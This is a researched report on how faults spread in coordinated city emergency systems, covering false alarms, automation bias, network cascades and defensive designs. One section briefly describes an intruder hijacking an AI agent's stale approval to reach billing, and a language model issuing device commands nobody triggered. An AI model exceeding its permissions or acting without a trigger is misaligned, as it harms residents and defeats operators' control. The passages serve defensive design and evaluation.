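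The SUV's driver, Brittney Gilliam, was on an outing with four girls aged between 6 and 17. *Family of Black girls handcuffed, held at gunpoint by Colorado police* (Slevin, 2024) reports prosecutors' findings that officers kept their guns drawn for about three and a half minutes, and took off the girls' handcuffs after about eight and a half, when they realised the car wasn't stolen. Prosecutors called the incident "unacceptable and preventable" but brought no charges, partly because the officers had followed their training for stopping a suspected stolen car. Gilliam sued, blaming racism in the police department, and Aurora agreed to pay $1.9 million to settle.

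The plate reader had read the number correctly. The error lay in treating a matching number as a matching vehicle, and a glance was enough to expose it, since an SUV is plainly not a motorcycle. But the officers could notice the contradiction only if they knew what kind of vehicle was missing. An alert that reduces a record to the word "stolen" removes the detail that a person would need to dispute it. (The SUV itself had been stolen months earlier and returned the next day, CBS News reported, so a search for its history might have misled the officers as well.)

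### Seven false alarms a day

Even careful reviewers would see mostly false alarms, because guns in schools are rare and there are many cameras. Suppose, with invented rates, that a school system has 7,000 cameras and each produces one false alarm every 1,000 days, or almost three years. Together, the cameras produce seven false alarms a day, or 2,555 a year. If a real gun appears once a year and the software always detects it, staff receive 2,556 alerts a year, of which one, or about 0.04 per cent, is real.

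Even if better cameras each made a mistake only once in 100,000 days (about 274 years), staff would still see 26 false alarms for every real gun.

If reviewers correctly cancelled 99 per cent of the 2,555 false alarms a year and always recognised the real gun, they would still approve about 26 false alarms, so only about one in 27 calls to the police would be real. For at least half the calls to be real, the reviewers could wrongly approve no more than one of the 2,555 false alarms.

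Accuracy is a poor measure of such a reviewer. Someone who cancelled every alert without looking would be right 99.96 per cent of the time but would miss the only real gun. Reviewers would also rarely see a real gun. If seven of them shared the work equally, each would see about one false alarm a day and a real gun once in seven years. In the 2014 911 outage, staff missed the significance of several thousand real alarms because their software had graded them as minor.

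Sending each alert to more people adds chances for error. Suppose 15 people receive each alert, as at Kenwood, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of acting on it after reviewers cancel it. With 2,555 cancelled alerts a year, someone would act on a cancelled alert about four times a year.

A city's coordinator would also raise alarms for crashes, gunshots, floods and many other events. If it had ten kinds of alarm, each as frequent as the gun alarms in the example, staff would receive 70 false alarms a day, or about one every 20 minutes.

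The real figures for Baltimore County are less extreme than the invented ones, but similar. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required police. So of every 1,000 objects the software flagged, about 40 reached the schools and fewer than one needed an officer. Matthews cautions that the other alerts were not all mistakes about guns, because some showed replicas or objects that deserved a closer look.

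The lawsuit alleges that the software gave the object in Allen's hand a 90 per cent probability of being a gun. Such a score probably measures how closely a picture resembles the pictures of guns used in training. If it were the actual chance of a gun, nine out of ten alerts with that score would show real guns, which is hard to reconcile with the inspector general's figures. A reviewer who reads the score that way will be far too worried.

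Omnilert could raise the threshold for an alert, but its software would then miss more guns. A lawsuit over a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 already alleges that the company's system was running but failed to detect the handgun before the attack. No court has ruled on the claim.

### Trust in the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review of experiments, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described two kinds of mistake: failing to act because the machine raised no alarm (an omission error) and following its advice when it is wrong (a commission error). Experts and beginners both made these mistakes, as did teams and individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent them. Parasuraman and Manzey traced the problem largely to attention,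 as people with several tasks check the underlying information less once a machine appears to be handling it.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues later measured this effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 per cent of scans correctly. When it was wrong, experience protected them only partly, and accuracy fell to 20 per cent among the least experienced and 46 per cent among the most experienced.

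Training in how AI works may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The group with sound advice scored an average of 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73 per cent.

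A little knowledge of AI could even make matters worse. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with help from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew somewhat more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

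Baltimore County's remedy was mainly more training. The county retrained its school administrators in November 2025, and the inspector general recommended sessions twice a year. This training teaches people whom to call and where to look for a cancellation, and may well help with that. Given the findings above, it would probably do less to stop someone from seeing a gun in a picture because the software has labelled it as one.

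Automation bias may not explain what the principal did. Someone who has a picture of a possible gun, cannot reach the safety staff and hasn't seen that the alert was cancelled may sensibly call for help, whatever raised the alarm. The three officials who cancelled the alert had received the same suggestion from the machine and rejected it.

A reviewer can also miss a real threat. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled baggage scans. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in 100 did. A reviewer who sees a real gun once in seven years is looking for a much rarer target, although the software has marked where to look.

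### When human review works

The Kenwood case is evidence both for and against human review. According to the lawsuit, the company's reviewers let the false alarm through, but the school system's officials caught it within two minutes. The county's overall figures are also good evidence that monitoring stops a great many false alarms before they reach a school, although they don't show how many real threats the reviewers dismissed.

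Reviewers do best at judgements they could make well without the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 paper by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination outperformed both when people alone were better than the AI, but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

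People are probably better than software at recognising a bag of crisps in an enlarged picture, but not at judging within a second or so whether five seismometers have recorded an earthquake. A city that has one person approve all its coordinator's recommendations would be treating these as the same job. Staff also seldom know in advance whether they or the software would do better on a particular alert.

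### What a reviewer needs

A person can stop an error only if there is time. ShakeAlert leaves none, but at Kenwood the first review took two minutes at most. Nobody messaged the patrol cars in the six minutes between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival, when a message could still have changed how officers approached the students.

The reviewer also needs information that did not come from the alert. In Aurora, it came from a database search. In Hawaii, it came from colleagues in the same room, who understood that the drill was a drill. At Kenwood, officials judged from the same pictures that had misled the software, but the pictures happened to be clear enough. When a picture is unclear, a second person looking at it adds little, and a phone call to someone who can see the student would help much more.

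Staff need the authority to correct an alert as well as send one, and they need to know in advance how to use it. Hawaii's officials had the legal power to correct the alert at any moment but had no message ready. The Lawyers' Committee proposes that nobody should be able to override a cancellation unless designated reviewers agree. This would have stopped the response at Kenwood, but it could also stop a principal from acting on something in the building that distant reviewers cannot see. Under Baltimore County's milder rule, administrators take their concerns to senior safety or school officials.

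Finally, a cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert, even second-hand. The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people get alerts, and that staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of as text messages, so that everyone sees the same format. Neither change would get a cancellation to someone who was sent a screenshot. The lawsuit alleges that the police received the Kenwood alert this way.

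The Lawyers' Committee suggests recording each cancellation automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send officers. Dispatch is a better place for the check because requests for officers normally pass through it, no matter who still has copies of the old alert. But the precinct had a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, so the dispatch software would have had to match that report to the cancelled alert by place and time. A real gunman could also appear at a school a few minutes after a false alarm, so the software would need to let the call through and show dispatchers the cancellation beside the new report, and dispatchers would need to tell the officers about both.

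## Are separate city systems safer than one coordinated system?

Police dispatchers can see that reviewers have cancelled a school's gun alert only if the city links the schools' software to the police's. The same link could carry a mistaken cancellation to dispatchers who are handling a real gunman. Connecting city services usually prevents some errors and lets others spread further.

### The case for coordination

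A coordinator can compare data that separate systems never bring together. In Port Alder, only the coordinator held readings from both the slow clocks and the correct ones. In the 2014 outage, TCS noticed the failing 911 calls by comparing two counts. The FCC credited open communication between TCS and Comcast with getting Comcast's calls through. It contrasted this with the confusion between CenturyLink and Intrado. But TCS and Comcast worked together without a shared control system, so a city can get some of the benefit of comparison without giving one system authority over everything.

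Coordination also makes better use of scarce staff. Suppose ten districts each have two ambulance crews, and each district has an average of one emergency under way at a time. If emergencies occur independently, a district has more than two at once about 8 per cent of the time, and someone has to wait. If all 20 crews serve the whole city, someone has to wait only when there are more than 20 emergencies at once, which happens 0.16 per cent of the time. This gain comes entirely from sending idle crews where they are needed, and it would be smaller in practice because crews can't cross a city instantly.

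Separate organisations can also make decisions that are sensible individually but dangerous in combination. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and 193 people died. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's analysis of the disaster. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour's design, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and how the ship was run, without knowing how their choices might interact. A city could make a similar mistake if its roads department closed a street on the day the fire service moved an engine to the far side of it. Someone who could see both plans would notice the problem.

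Integration can cause the same kind of accident, though. Leveson and colleagues also describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded. Engineers expected this noise, but the software mistook it for a landing and switched off the engines, and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the designers had overlooked an interaction that existed only because the two were connected.

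### Ten districts or one system

Suppose each of a city's ten districts has its own emergency system, which fails on 1 per cent of days, independently of the others. Together the districts lose an average of 36.5 district-days of service a year. If the city replaces these systems with one joint system that also fails on 1 per cent of days, all ten districts lose service on an average of 3.65 days a year, which is also 36.5 district-days.

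The expected loss is the same, but the joint system concentrates it on days when all ten districts fail. With separate systems, at least one district loses service on about 35 days a year, and two or more lose it on the same day only once or twice a year. All ten fail together on one day in 100 with the joint system, compared with one day in 10²⁰ (a probability of 0.01¹⁰) with separate systems.

Ten districts failing together probably does more than ten times the harm of one failing alone. When one fails, its neighbours can answer its calls and lend it ambulances, but when all ten fail, none can help the others. As a rough estimate, suppose harm rises with the square of the number of failed districts, so one failure counts as 1 and ten together count as 100. The joint system then causes an average of 1 unit of harm a day, and the separate systems cause 0.11. To match the separate systems,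 the joint one would have to fail about one-ninth as often, on one day in 900.

The joint system might be that reliable. With the combined budget of ten systems, it could afford engineers on duty all night and a full second site, while ten small systems might each fail on more than 1 per cent of days. The assumption that harm rises with the square is also arbitrary. If harm rose less steeply, the joint system would not have to be so much more reliable.

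The figure of one day in 10²⁰ holds only if the ten systems fail independently. If the shared fraction in the beta-factor model is a tenth, all ten fail together on one day in 1,000, or about once in three years. By the measure used above, the separate systems would still do only about a fifth of the harm of the joint one. But a city that buys the same product for all ten districts and connects them to the same time server may have a much higher shared fraction, which would give it most of the risk of a joint system without the benefits.

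### What the FCC concluded about 911

The FCC weighed the same trade-off after the 2014 outage, when phone companies were moving 911 functions from local switches to a few distant servers. The advantages of consolidation it listed included fewer sites, fewer staff and lower costs, which might mean lower prices for customers. Fewer sites also means fewer targets for attackers.

The main disadvantage of central servers was that one failure could affect many more people. The FCC wrote that the failure of even a large local switch affects up to a few hundred thousand customers nearby, whereas a central server can serve millions or even tens of millions.

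Concentration can also make recovery harder. When a large service fails, callers redial and their equipment tries to reconnect, all at about the same time. This surge can overwhelm even a backup built to carry more than the whole normal load. The FCC listed such surges among the factors behind several large failures of internet-based services, including a worldwide Skype outage in December 2010 that lasted about 24 hours.

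An emergency phone authority in Boulder, Colorado, argued that a state cannot easily leave a provider that fails, because few companies are qualified and switching is expensive. The FCC agreed that market forces alone were unlikely to protect the service. A city that has connected all its departments to one company's coordinator would probably find it at least as hard to leave.

Some of this evidence may be skewed toward large failures. Phone companies generally have to report an outage to the FCC only if it lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes, such as 15,000 users for an hour. Many small failures of local switches would fall below this threshold, so the records would make concentrated systems look worse by comparison.

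The FCC wanted companies to keep the new technology rather than return to local switches, but to spread its functions over more sites and make the change to a backup automatic. A backup helps only if it does not share the fault. During the 2014 outage, officials in Brunswick County, North Carolina, transferred their calls to another centre and lost none, whereas in Washington the neighbouring centres had generally lost service too.

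### When linked networks collapse

Physicists have studied a more general version of the problem, in which two networks depend on each other. The best-known result is in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010). The paper's example is a network of power stations and a network of computers that control them. Each station needs one computer, and that computer needs the station for electricity. Within each network, links join the nodes (the stations or computers) at random. A node works only if its partner works and it remains connected to the main body of its own network.

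When some stations fail at random, their computers stop, which cuts other computers off from the main body of the control network. Those computers stop too, and so do the stations that depend on them. The failures spread back and forth between stations and computers until they die out or nothing is left running.

In a single random network whose nodes have k links on average, a large connected group of nodes survives as long as more than 1/k of the nodes remain. For two such networks that depend on each other, Buldyrev and colleagues calculated a threshold of about 2.46/k. With an average of four links per node, a single network can lose up to 75 per cent of its nodes before it falls apart, while the linked pair can lose only 39 per cent.

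Linked networks also collapse with less warning. By the same equations, if 38 per cent of the nodes in a very large pair fail, the cascade stops with 37 per cent still working. If 40 per cent fail, the cascade continues until no nodes work. A single network that lost 40 per cent would still have 53 per cent of its original nodes connected and working. According to *Multilayer network science* (2025), a review of the field, experiments have since confirmed the predicted abrupt transition in coupled layers of superconducting material.

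The model's own formula suggests that it doesn't fit real infrastructure closely. If nodes have fewer than 2.46 links on average, the required fraction is above 100 per cent, so the two networks could not work even without damage. Poland's power grid works, yet it has only 2.42 links per node in a standard computer version with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines.

A city breaks at least three of the model's assumptions:

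- Dependence is rarely mutual and complete. Traffic lights need electricity, but a power station does not need any particular traffic light, and a battery can keep a signal running through a power cut.
- A node can work without the main network. New York's traffic signals lost contact with the centre in 2019 and carried on with their own timing.
- Links are not random, because cables and roads mostly join places that are near each other.

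The last assumption affects how a collapse unfolds. *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* (2026) reports that damage grows outward from one place when nodes depend only on others nearby, but that a cascade brings down the whole system abruptly when nodes can depend on others anywhere in the network. A coordinator would move a city toward the more dangerous arrangement, since a junction in the north would depend on the same server as a siren in the south.

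### When links help

Other models reach a more favourable conclusion. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, used a *sandpile model* to study load, such as electricity that one grid passes to another. In this model, grains of sand fall on random nodes. A node that exceeds its capacity topples and passes a grain to each of its neighbours, which may topple in turn.

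Brummitt and colleagues simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes each and varied the probability that a node had a link to the other network. Raising that probability from 0.001 to about 0.075, which increased the number of links from two to about 150, cut the chance of a cascade that toppled more than half of one network by about 70 per cent. The neighbouring network absorbed the extra load and rarely sent much of it back.

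With more links than that, large cascades became more common again. Load could return more easily, and each new link raised the capacity of the nodes at its ends, so the networks held more sand. The largest cascades across both networks grew with every added link. Two neighbouring cities that each added just enough links to protect themselves could therefore make the worst regional failure slightly worse. They might also disagree about how many links to build, because in the simulations the network with less capacity did best with fewer links than the other.

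Brummitt's result supports sharing crews and overflow calls between districts, but it has little bearing on sharing data. When an ambulance crew takes a call from the next district, that district has one call fewer to handle. Sharing an error copies it instead. When Telstra's time server sent out a date in 2006, the servers that received it became wrong too, and Telstra's server was still wrong.

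*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) has the model closest to a coordinator, a simulation of the Polish grid with a communications network and a control centre. The centre collected measurements once a minute from every node it could reach, and cut supply or demand where lines were overloaded. The researchers made 5 per cent of the nodes fail at random and varied how many stations were connected to the centre.

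The effect of connecting stations to the communications network depended on what happened when a connection failed. In one version of the test, the communications equipment had reliable batteries. In another, it could lose power, but a station that lost contact kept running without central control. In both, the grid withstood failures better when more stations were connected. In a third version, a station shut down as soon as its communications failed, and more connections made the grid weaker. Korkali and colleagues called that version extreme because engineers normally try to design out such dependence. When the researchers repeated the test with a model like Buldyrev's, the best number of connections was zero, because that model includes the ways a link can spread failure but not its benefits.

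This is good evidence that central control can make a system sturdier against equipment failures, provided the equipment can run without central control. But the simulated control centre never received a false measurement and always chose the best action it could, so the model doesn't cover a coordinator that keeps running but makes mistakes, like the one that sent Port Alder's ambulance to a blocked bridge.

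### Are accidents normal?

Charles Perrow thought that small failures would inevitably combine into accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems, and he wanted to break such systems up. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he calls such an accident *normal* only if it happens even though everyone tried hard to be safe. A system built from modules can keep a failure in one module from spreading to the others. Perrow called for "vast decentralizations" of infrastructure, and for abandoning nuclear plants because nobody could divide them up.

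Perrow also saw a dilemma in systems that are not split up. Operators on the spot must be able to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires central control, because what one operator does immediately affects the others. An organisation cannot fully have both. This is less of a problem for issuing building permits, which is complicated but can wait a few days, than for sending ambulances, which must happen immediately.

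The main reply came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. According to Roberts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, their work began in the mid-1980s. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. These had expert staff, put safety first, paid close attention to small problems and let the people nearest a problem act on it. For example, even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing.

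Normal-accident and high-reliability theorists disagreed less than their debate suggests. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1998), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, accepted that the idea of normal accidents "appears to be as well grounded in experience as in theory". Perrow concedes that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident, because managers had failed to run the plants safely. By this standard, neither the 911 outage nor the collapse of New York's wireless network was a normal accident. The FCC called the outage preventable, and the government had warned operators about the date that caused the network's collapse. ShakeAlert's false alarm is a better candidate, because three unrelated faults happened to combine within seconds.

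Leveson and colleagues found serious flaws in both Perrow's work and the Berkeley researchers' work. Perrow had sorted whole industries by complexity and coupling, but the ones that should have been most dangerous often were not. Commercial aircraft have a very low accident rate, while mining, which Perrow ranked fairly low, has historically been very dangerous. Perrow had also admitted that an industry's low number of accidents might have influenced where he placed it. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations because they were safe, so they could not tell whether the habits they observed were the reason. Many of those organisations also had stable technology and safety as their main purpose. A city adding AI to its emergency services has neither advantage, since the technology is new and the city also wants speed and savings.

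Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited and controlled the handover of aircraft between them, and kept planes far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. If so, air traffic control supports Perrow's preference for modules, although the Berkeley researchers had used it as evidence against his theory. It also shows that a general choice between central and separate systems is too crude, because each sector makes its own decisions within rules set for the whole airspace.

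The same reasoning limits how much a city can leave to its districts. Leveson and colleagues point out that the sailor's power to abort a landing is safe because the sailor can only call a landing off, and the sky around a carrier is usually empty. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing for good reasons may fly too close to a plane taking off from a crossing runway, and only someone who can see both runways can prevent it. A district that returns its traffic lights to a fixed timetable is roughly in the sailor's position, but diverting traffic across its boundary is more like the pilot's decision, because the safety of the diversion depends on roads the district's staff cannot see.

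## Which designs keep a fault from spreading, and how can a city test them?

A city can keep one coordinator and still limit how far its mistakes spread, much as air traffic control does by dividing airspace into sectors. A sensor fault first distorts the coordinator's estimate, which leads to a command that changes what devices do, and a message about the change may reach thousands of people. Designers can put a barrier at each of these steps. Consistency checks and signed readings stop some false data before it affects the estimate, but a fault in a shared component can pass both.

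### One link, one vote

Counting the stations on one faulty link as a single source would probably have prevented the false earthquake alert of December 2025. A city can count any group of sensors this way if it records what each one depends on, such as its data link, clock, power supply and software. Sensors that share a clock may use different links, so the city should count sources once by link and once by clock, and use the lower total.

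Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has 12 sensors, three on each of four links, and raises an alarm when three sensors trigger in the same hour. Each sensor triggers falsely in one hour in 100, and each link has a fault in one hour in 1,000 that makes all three of its sensors trigger. A single link fault is enough to cause a false alarm. The city gets about 37 false alarms a year, 35 of them caused by link faults. If the alarm instead requires sensors on three different links to trigger in the same hour, the total falls to about one a year.

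The stricter rule also misses more real events. A crash that only two links' sensors can detect never raises an alarm, and a link that is out of service cannot contribute a vote.

Weather is also a shared cause, and an older handbook from the American highway agency FHWA lists which traffic sensors it affects. Fog, rain and snow make video detection worse. Heavy rain, snow and dense fog can also make passive infrared sensors less sensitive, so on a foggy night the two kinds should share one vote. Microwave radar typically works in bad weather at the short distances involved, so it is a good second vote. But one type of radar may not detect stopped vehicles, so it can't be relied on to confirm the stationary queue after a crash.

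AI models that analyse the feeds need to be counted the same way, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The only evidence for this way of counting is arithmetic and one false alert, and the method works only if the record of what the sensors share is correct.

### Permissions for one task at a time

If the estimate is wrong anyway, or an intruder controls the coordinator, the harm depends on what the coordinator is allowed to order. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from security agencies in five countries, advises giving each AI agent its own identity, only the access its task needs, and a temporary credential for each high-impact action. It also recommends that software check permission at every request. In its hypothetical example, a company approves a customer-support agent's access once, at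 start-up. An intruder takes over a scheduling add-on and, because the agent still relies on the old approval, gains access to billing and refunds.

Port Alder's coordinator can command four services. If the city gave each service its own agent and credential, someone who took over the alerts agent could send false alerts but couldn't change a traffic light. Someone who took over the coordinator could still ask all four agents to act, so each agent would also need its own rules for refusing requests, such as a limit on the size of an alert.

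Checking each request takes time and adds a part that can fail. The agencies recommend a central service that approves every request, but if it stopped, no agent could act. The city would therefore have to decide beforehand which actions can go ahead without it.

Narrow permissions mainly limit intruders and agents that stray from their task. The best evidence for them comes from Fort Scott, where separate police and industrial systems kept working through the ransomware attack of August 2026. Narrow permissions would not have changed the accidental failures of April 2014, April 2019 and January 2025, because no part of the systems involved exceeded its authority.

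### Commands without a target

The evacuation warning of 9 January 2025 went to all of Los Angeles County because that was the system's default when the boundary disappeared, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Technology Wasn't Responsible for Altadena, CA, Wildfire Alert Failures, Company Says* (2025).

A safer design treats a missing target as an error. The software rejects the command and displays the reason, and a sender who wants to alert the whole county has to select it explicitly. The software can also compare the number of people in the target area with the number the sender expected. If an alert meant for 50,000 people is about to reach ten million, its audience is 200 times too large, which a simple program can detect.

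A check on an alert's target area has to come after the last point where that area can be lost. Los Angeles staff had drawn the area correctly, so a check at the drawing stage would have passed the alert. The federal gateway could instead send back the area it received and wait for the county's software to confirm that it matches the one staff drew.

A city can test how its software handles a missing boundary by submitting an alert with no target area on a test system, without knowing why a boundary might vanish. Genasys's repair tells the user that the alert will go to everyone, but a hurried user may click past that message. Refusing to send the alert is a stronger safeguard, but in a fast-moving fire it leaves people without a warning until someone draws the area again. The software could shorten that delay by offering the last area it saved correctly.

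### How much may change at once

A command can have a valid target and still be wrong, so a city can also limit the size of each change. The AI agent in Beijing's Haidian district reportedly lengthens a green light by no more than 15 seconds. On a 90-second cycle, wrongly adding 15 seconds every time could still cause ten minutes of extra waiting in an hour, so the city also needs a limit on the total change per hour or per day.

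A change that affects many devices can go out in stages. Suppose a coordinator has a new timing plan for 360 junctions. It changes five, waits three minutes (two signal cycles), and compares the queues with its forecast. If they match, it changes ten more and repeats the check, then continues with 20, 40, 80, 160 and the remaining 45. A mistake that shows up at once disrupts five junctions instead of 360. The whole rollout takes only 18 minutes, though, so the checks will miss a mistake that takes an hour to build up.

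A fire engine can't wait eighteen minutes for green lights. Its route has only a few junctions, so the city can make small urgent changes at once and roll out large ones in stages.

A limit on change would probably have helped most in the Telstra outage of July 2026, when clocks moved back twenty years in one step. Equipment that refused any jump of more than a few seconds would have kept the right date. The limit would also block corrections to a clock that was already badly wrong, so an engineer needs a way to override it.

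### Checks between a language model and its devices

Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues (2026), in *SafeOrchestrate*, built software that checks a language model's commands before any device receives them. A user might ask for a conveyor belt to start whenever a robot arm is holding something. The software handles this in four steps:

1. A language model turns the sentence into a logical rule: holding an item implies that the belt starts.
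2. A language model matches each half of the rule to a real device function. The condition must match a sensor reading and the action must match a command.
3. An ordinary program reads the sensors once and drops the action if the condition is false.
4. A solver, a program that finds contradictions between logical statements, checks the action against the user's other rules and any safety rules, such as "never start the belt during an emergency stop".

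The researchers tested this on eight simulated tasks in homes, a greenhouse and a factory, running each part of a task ten times. For comparison, they let a language model call the device functions directly for up to three rounds. They measured the share of required commands that each system carried out. They also scored each sequence of commands by counting the additions, deletions and replacements needed to correct it, dividing by the length of the longer of the actual and correct sequences, and subtracting the result from 1. If a doorbell should lower the music, notify the resident and restore the music, a system that omits the last step scores 1 − 1/3, or 67 per cent.

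| Task | Required commands, direct | Sequence, direct | Required commands, checked | Sequence, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights follow occupancy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Air conditioning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Robot workflow | 80 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Greenhouse | 83 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Washing machine finishes | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Doorbell | 17 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| Alarm clock | 25 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
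| Coming and leaving home | 80 | 17 | 100 | 92 |

The direct model sometimes acted when nothing had triggered the action, or confused a command to switch on the air conditioning with a query about whether it was on. The steps that prevent such errors are mostly simple, which is encouraging for a city.

The gap may be smaller with current systems, because the direct model was GPT-4.1, from 2025. The three-round limit may also have held it back on longer tasks. Ten successes in ten runs are limited evidence of reliability, because a system that fails 26 per cent of the time still has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

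The larger limits, which Ashfaq and colleagues acknowledge, concern safety. The list of safety rules was empty in every test, so the results show that the software follows instructions, but not that it blocks dangerous commands. The only evidence that it can resolve a conflict between two rules is a worked example. Rules that trigger several actions at once skip the solver, and a coordinator would need such rules to respond to a crash by sending an ambulance, changing the lights and issuing an alert. The software does not check what happened after a command, and the researchers did not measure its speed or test it on a large system.

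Two more weaknesses would matter in a city. The checks rely on sensor data being correct, so they would have approved Port Alder's route over the blocked bridge. And when the software cannot match part of an instruction to a device, it takes no action and logs the failure without telling the user. That is harmless for a lamp, but an ambulance request could be lost unnoticed, as calls were in the 911 outage of 2014.

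### The monitor in the signal cabinet

If a bad command gets past every check, only the device that receives it can still stop it. Traffic signals have a good safeguard for this, a piece of hardware called a conflict monitor. It is separate from the controller, the small computer in a roadside cabinet that sets which lights are green. If the monitor detects an unsafe condition, such as green lights for two conflicting streams of traffic, it overrides the controller and makes every signal flash, according to MARC (2023), the regional council for the Kansas City area.

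The monitor works because it depends on little else in the system. It checks the voltages in the cabinet, according to the U.S. Access Board, so it responds to what the lights are doing and not to what the controller's software has ordered. It needs no data link and does not use the coordinator's assessment of the junction. TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual* calls for red flashes only after a malfunction, and American drivers treat flashing red as a stop sign. In Florida, the monitor may start the flashing at any time, according to the state's transport department, FDOT.

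Traffic moves slowly through a busy junction with flashing red lights, which delays any ambulance in the queue. The monitor also doesn't respond to errors that only cause inconvenience. Port Alder's signals were 60 seconds out of sync with the state's, but no junction showed conflicting greens, so the monitors would not have intervened.

Other devices need different defaults. A siren should stay silent, and a dispatcher needs a map and a radio to fall back on. Traffic signals can run on their own timing, as New York's did in April 2019. FHWA describes systems in which the controller at each junction makes many of the decisions and a central computer supervises.

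A default also has to last as long as the repair, which the stored time at New York's radio sites did not.

### Cancellations that reach every copy

Once a false alert has gone out, the remaining safeguard is a correction that reaches everyone who received it. At Kenwood High School in October 2025, staff cancelled the gun alert within two minutes, but the principal overlooked the cancellation, which came in a separate text. If recipients open a link to one shared record, the cancellation can replace the alert for all of them. The system can also record who received the alert and send them the correction.

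An expiry time printed on the alert image would carry over to screenshots, which neither method reaches. The Kenwood alert went out at 7:04 p.m. and the principal reported it at 7:17, so an alert marked "void after 7:14 unless renewed" would have expired by then. But if there had been a real gunman, someone would have had to renew the alert during the emergency, and an alert that lapsed by mistake could send officers home.

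Corrections have to reach software as well. Each conclusion an agent draws needs a record of the reports it relies on, so that withdrawing one report marks everything that depends on it as doubtful. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents show where the key parts of a response came from, although mainly for accountability. These ideas come from cases like Kenwood and from ordinary software practice, but a busy coordinator would have to store and recheck a great many links.

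### Backups that take over by themselves

In the 911 outage of April 2014, a working router in Miami stood idle for six hours because a person had to switch calls to it. A gateway could have switched them automatically by counting completed calls. Suppose it switches when at least ten of its last 20 calls fail. If 2 per cent of calls normally fail, the chance of this happening by accident in any 20 calls is about two in a trillion. More than 6,600 calls failed in those six hours, or about 18 a minute, so a gateway handling a quarter of them would have had 20 failed calls in under five minutes.

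The backup must not share the fault. If a certain kind of call had made the router fail, an automatic switch would have sent the same calls to the backup in Miami, which would have failed too. The switch therefore needs a limit, such as one change an hour without human approval, or two faulty routers could pass the traffic back and forth.

Practice shows whether the backup works and whether staff know how to use it. The simplest form is to split the calls evenly between the two routers every day, so that both are always in use. But this might have made the 2014 outage worse, because Miami's program probably had a log limit too, and with equal traffic the two logs could have filled up at about the same time. A city can share the load and still stagger things like counters, updates and restarts.

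### When waiting costs lives

Most of these barriers add delay, which matters in an earthquake because the strong waves travel roughly 3.5 kilometres a second. If the software waits two more seconds for data from a station on a different link, the radius of the area that gets no useful warning grows by seven kilometres. If that radius was 30 kilometres, the area grows by about half.

A city can calculate how sure it should be of a danger before it warns people. Let C be the harm from a needless warning, L the harm that a justified warning prevents, and p the probability that the danger is real. Warning is better than silence when pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L). If L is 99 times C, the city should warn when p is greater than 1 per cent. But C and L do not stay fixed, because people who receive many false alarms may ignore a justified warning, which then prevents less harm.

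A coordinator can avoid some of this conflict by requiring more evidence for actions that are harder to undo. Three stations on one link could be enough to open fire-station doors, which can easily be reversed, while a phone alert to a whole region would require confirmation from a second link.

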